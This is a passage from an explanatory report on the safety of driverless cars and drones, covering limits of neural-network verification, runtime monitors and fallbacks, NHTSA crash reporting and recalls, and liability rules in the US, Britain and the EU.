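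By 2025 the best tools could prove narrow properties of networks with millions of parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. An annual competition for these tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but many of the test problems for it let only a few pixels change. The same tools can fail on a much smaller network if every pixel may change. Nobody has published a proof that a complete learned driving model avoids collisions, partly because of the size of such models and partly because the proof would need a mathematical definition of which camera images contain a pedestrian.

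The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that a series of turns keeps two aircraft apart, or what happens if both aircraft follow ACAS Xu. They also assume that the distance and speed readings are correct. The arithmetic can matter too, as it did for the Patriot. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT later showed that rounding errors can let a network fail on inputs that a verification tool has declared safe.

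A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A proof could have confirmed that Uber's software waited one second before emergency braking, because the designers had specified that delay. Proof therefore works best against bugs and does little about specification errors, which caused most of the harm in Tempe and San Francisco.

### Runtime monitors and the danger of stopping

A runtime monitor is separate software that watches a machine and overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. Because the machine's planner may be too complex to verify, engineers pair it with a fallback controller that is simple enough to check thoroughly. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement in 2001. The monitor leaves the planner in control as long as the fallback could still take over at the next check and keep the machine safe.

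The RSS formula gives the distance at which the monitor must take over, if the obstacle is treated as a stationary front car and the time between checks replaces the response time. For example, a monitor might check every 0.1 s, with a planner that could accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks and a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the monitor has to take over if an obstacle is less than 21 m away, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car can then stop in time whatever the planner does, provided that the monitor has the right distance and the brakes work as assumed.

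The first of those conditions is the weak point. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 encounters and the monitor catches 99% of these choices, leaving one dangerous encounter in a million. If half of the dangerous choices happen because the tracking software missed an object, and the monitor uses the same list of objects, it can't catch that half. About one encounter in 20,000 then remains dangerous, 50 times as many. A monitor therefore needs its own sensors, or at least its own way of interpreting the readings. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as such a monitor in Tempe, but Uber's software had disabled it.

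Braking is also the wrong fallback in some places. If a robotaxi stops on a freeway 100 m beyond a blind bend, a driver who comes round the bend at 30 m/s and takes 1.5 s to react covers 45 m before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 55 m, the driver still hits the robotaxi at more than 15 m/s. A delivery robot that stops on a level crossing also risks being hit, and a multicopter drone that stops its motors in the air falls. When two cars meet, monitors that make both brake can prevent a collision but leave the cars deadlocked.

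In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)). He objected that fire and ambulance crews don't bring extra people to drive abandoned cars away (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

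Designers can add more fallbacks, such as pulling over or clearing a junction before stopping. The monitor must then select one, which requires information about the road and other traffic. A Cruise car with a rule of this kind dragged a pedestrian because its software pulled over when it should have stayed still. Each fallback makes the monitor more like a planner and harder to verify.

### Federal standards before release

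US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well a driverless car drives. Some states, including California, require a permit. NHTSA began work on performance requirements in March 2026, and Morrison wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends. The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" and objective tests for them, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes. But companies can tune their software to a published test, and testing one driverless car alone on a track won't show how two of them interact.

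According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. The draft required each manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe. It also covered monitoring after release. The regulation doesn't bind US manufacturers unless NHTSA writes it into national rules.

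### Reporting crashes

Once cars are on the road, NHTSA learns of many faults through a standing order, first issued in 2021, that requires companies to report crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to about 100 named companies and covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before impact. The table gives the rules for driverless systems.

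| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed a tow |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with any property damage if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |

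A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A company that reports may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the description of the crash. The description is usually the only part of the report that explains how two machines collided.

Even a light bump between two robotaxis from one company should produce a report if it causes any damage, because one of the cars must have struck the other. A standoff without contact doesn't count as a crash, so the order wouldn't have required a report on either of the Austin standoffs.

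When NHTSA applied in 2026 to extend the order's paperwork approval, several organisations asked for changes, but the agency declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for comparing companies, and says the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding defects in one company's cars but poorly suited to finding problems between machines, which may show up as hundreds of near misses before the first collision. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

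Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems. NHTSA says its contact with the reporting companies, which include makers of driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company's report under the order led NHTSA to open an investigation within five days (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The school bus investigation began with news coverage (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)), because the car hadn't touched anyone and Waymo had no crash to report under the order.

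### How a software recall proceeds

An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff collect incidents and send the company detailed questions. If they still suspect a defect, they can move on to an engineering analysis and eventually order a recall. Most companies start a recall before they are ordered to. A company that decides its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describe the defect and provide a free remedy. Carmakers normally have to write to every owner and wait for a response. A robotaxi company often owns all the cars and can update them itself, so it may file the recall after the repair is finished.

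The school bus case went through most of these stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| November 17, 2025 | Waymo finishes updating its cars |
| December 3, 2025 | NHTSA sends Waymo a formal request for information |
| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query to check whether the remedy worked |

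Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused requests from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. The recall query covers 2,895 cars. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. If the operator gave the wrong answer, fixing the driving software wouldn't have prevented the mistake. A recall repairs the defect the company has identified, which may be only part of the problem.

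NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride on May 6, 2026, after the company's cars had been in 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. Avride recalled 223 vehicles on August 20, with updates due by August 31, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. It took 16 crashes in ordinary traffic to prompt this investigation, and a fault that appears only when two driverless cars meet would take much longer to cause that many.

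### Who investigates

NHTSA looks for defects and can force a recall, while the NTSB looks for causes and can only make recommendations. NTSB reports are usually more thorough, as they were in Tempe. Both agencies are examining the school bus incidents. The NTSB named Waymo and the Austin school district as parties to its investigation, so they contribute information and technical staff. If two companies' robotaxis collided, the NTSB could make both companies parties and compare their logs, as the MIT and Cornell teams did voluntarily in 2007. But the NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate and would probably pass over a minor one.

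The FAA sets the rules for drones and can suspend an operator's permission to fly. Operators of small drones under its standard rules must report a crash within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The NTSB's definition of a drone accident covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to a drone with FAA airworthiness approval. Armed forces generally investigate crashes of their own machines.

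### Who pays when both machines met their specifications

No known contact between robotaxis has yet led to a dispute between two makers. One could arise if the two cars on the bend, each keeping enough room to stop for a stationary obstacle, came from different companies and a passenger was injured.

US product liability is mostly state law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, so a passenger can't claim one if both cars matched their specifications. The passenger would have to argue that the specification itself was defective and, in many states, show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

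On the bend, both cars could have stopped within the 40 m available if either had approached at about 10 m/s instead of 15. The passenger could therefore argue that each design was defective, and a jury could divide the blame by percentage. In a 2025 case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame for a death to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

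The claim is much harder if only a shared rule would have prevented the crash. Each company could argue that adding a radio to its own car would not have helped, because the other company's car couldn't have understood the messages. The passenger could also sue the companies for negligence as operators, but would still need both cars' logs and experts to interpret them.

In Britain, the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving vehicle can be compensated without proving that anything was wrong with the software. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, including another car's insurer or a manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adapts that law to a new system of authorisation. It also makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives,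 and requires safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting the maker's own specification is no defence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect that is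 likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the passenger must prove | A defective design or negligence | That an automated vehicle driving itself caused the accident | A defect that caused the harm |
| Who pays first | Whichever company settles or loses in court | The vehicle's insurer | Any manufacturer found liable, for the whole loss |
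| How the companies share the cost | By percentage of fault, with rules that vary by state | Insurers recover from each other or from manufacturers | Manufacturers recover from each other under national law |

The British system is the simplest for the passenger. The European rules come next, because a company can't reduce what it owes the passenger by blaming the other company's car. It is less certain how a European court would treat two cars that are safe separately but dangerous together. The directive tells courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used together with the product in question, which seems to be aimed at connected devices more than at unrelated cars that meet on the road. A court could still decide that people are entitled to expect a driverless car to cope with another company's, since such meetings are foreseeable.

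Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose robotaxi is wrecked by a competitor's must rely on other law. It would have to show that the competitor was at fault, which may mean handing over its own logs as well.
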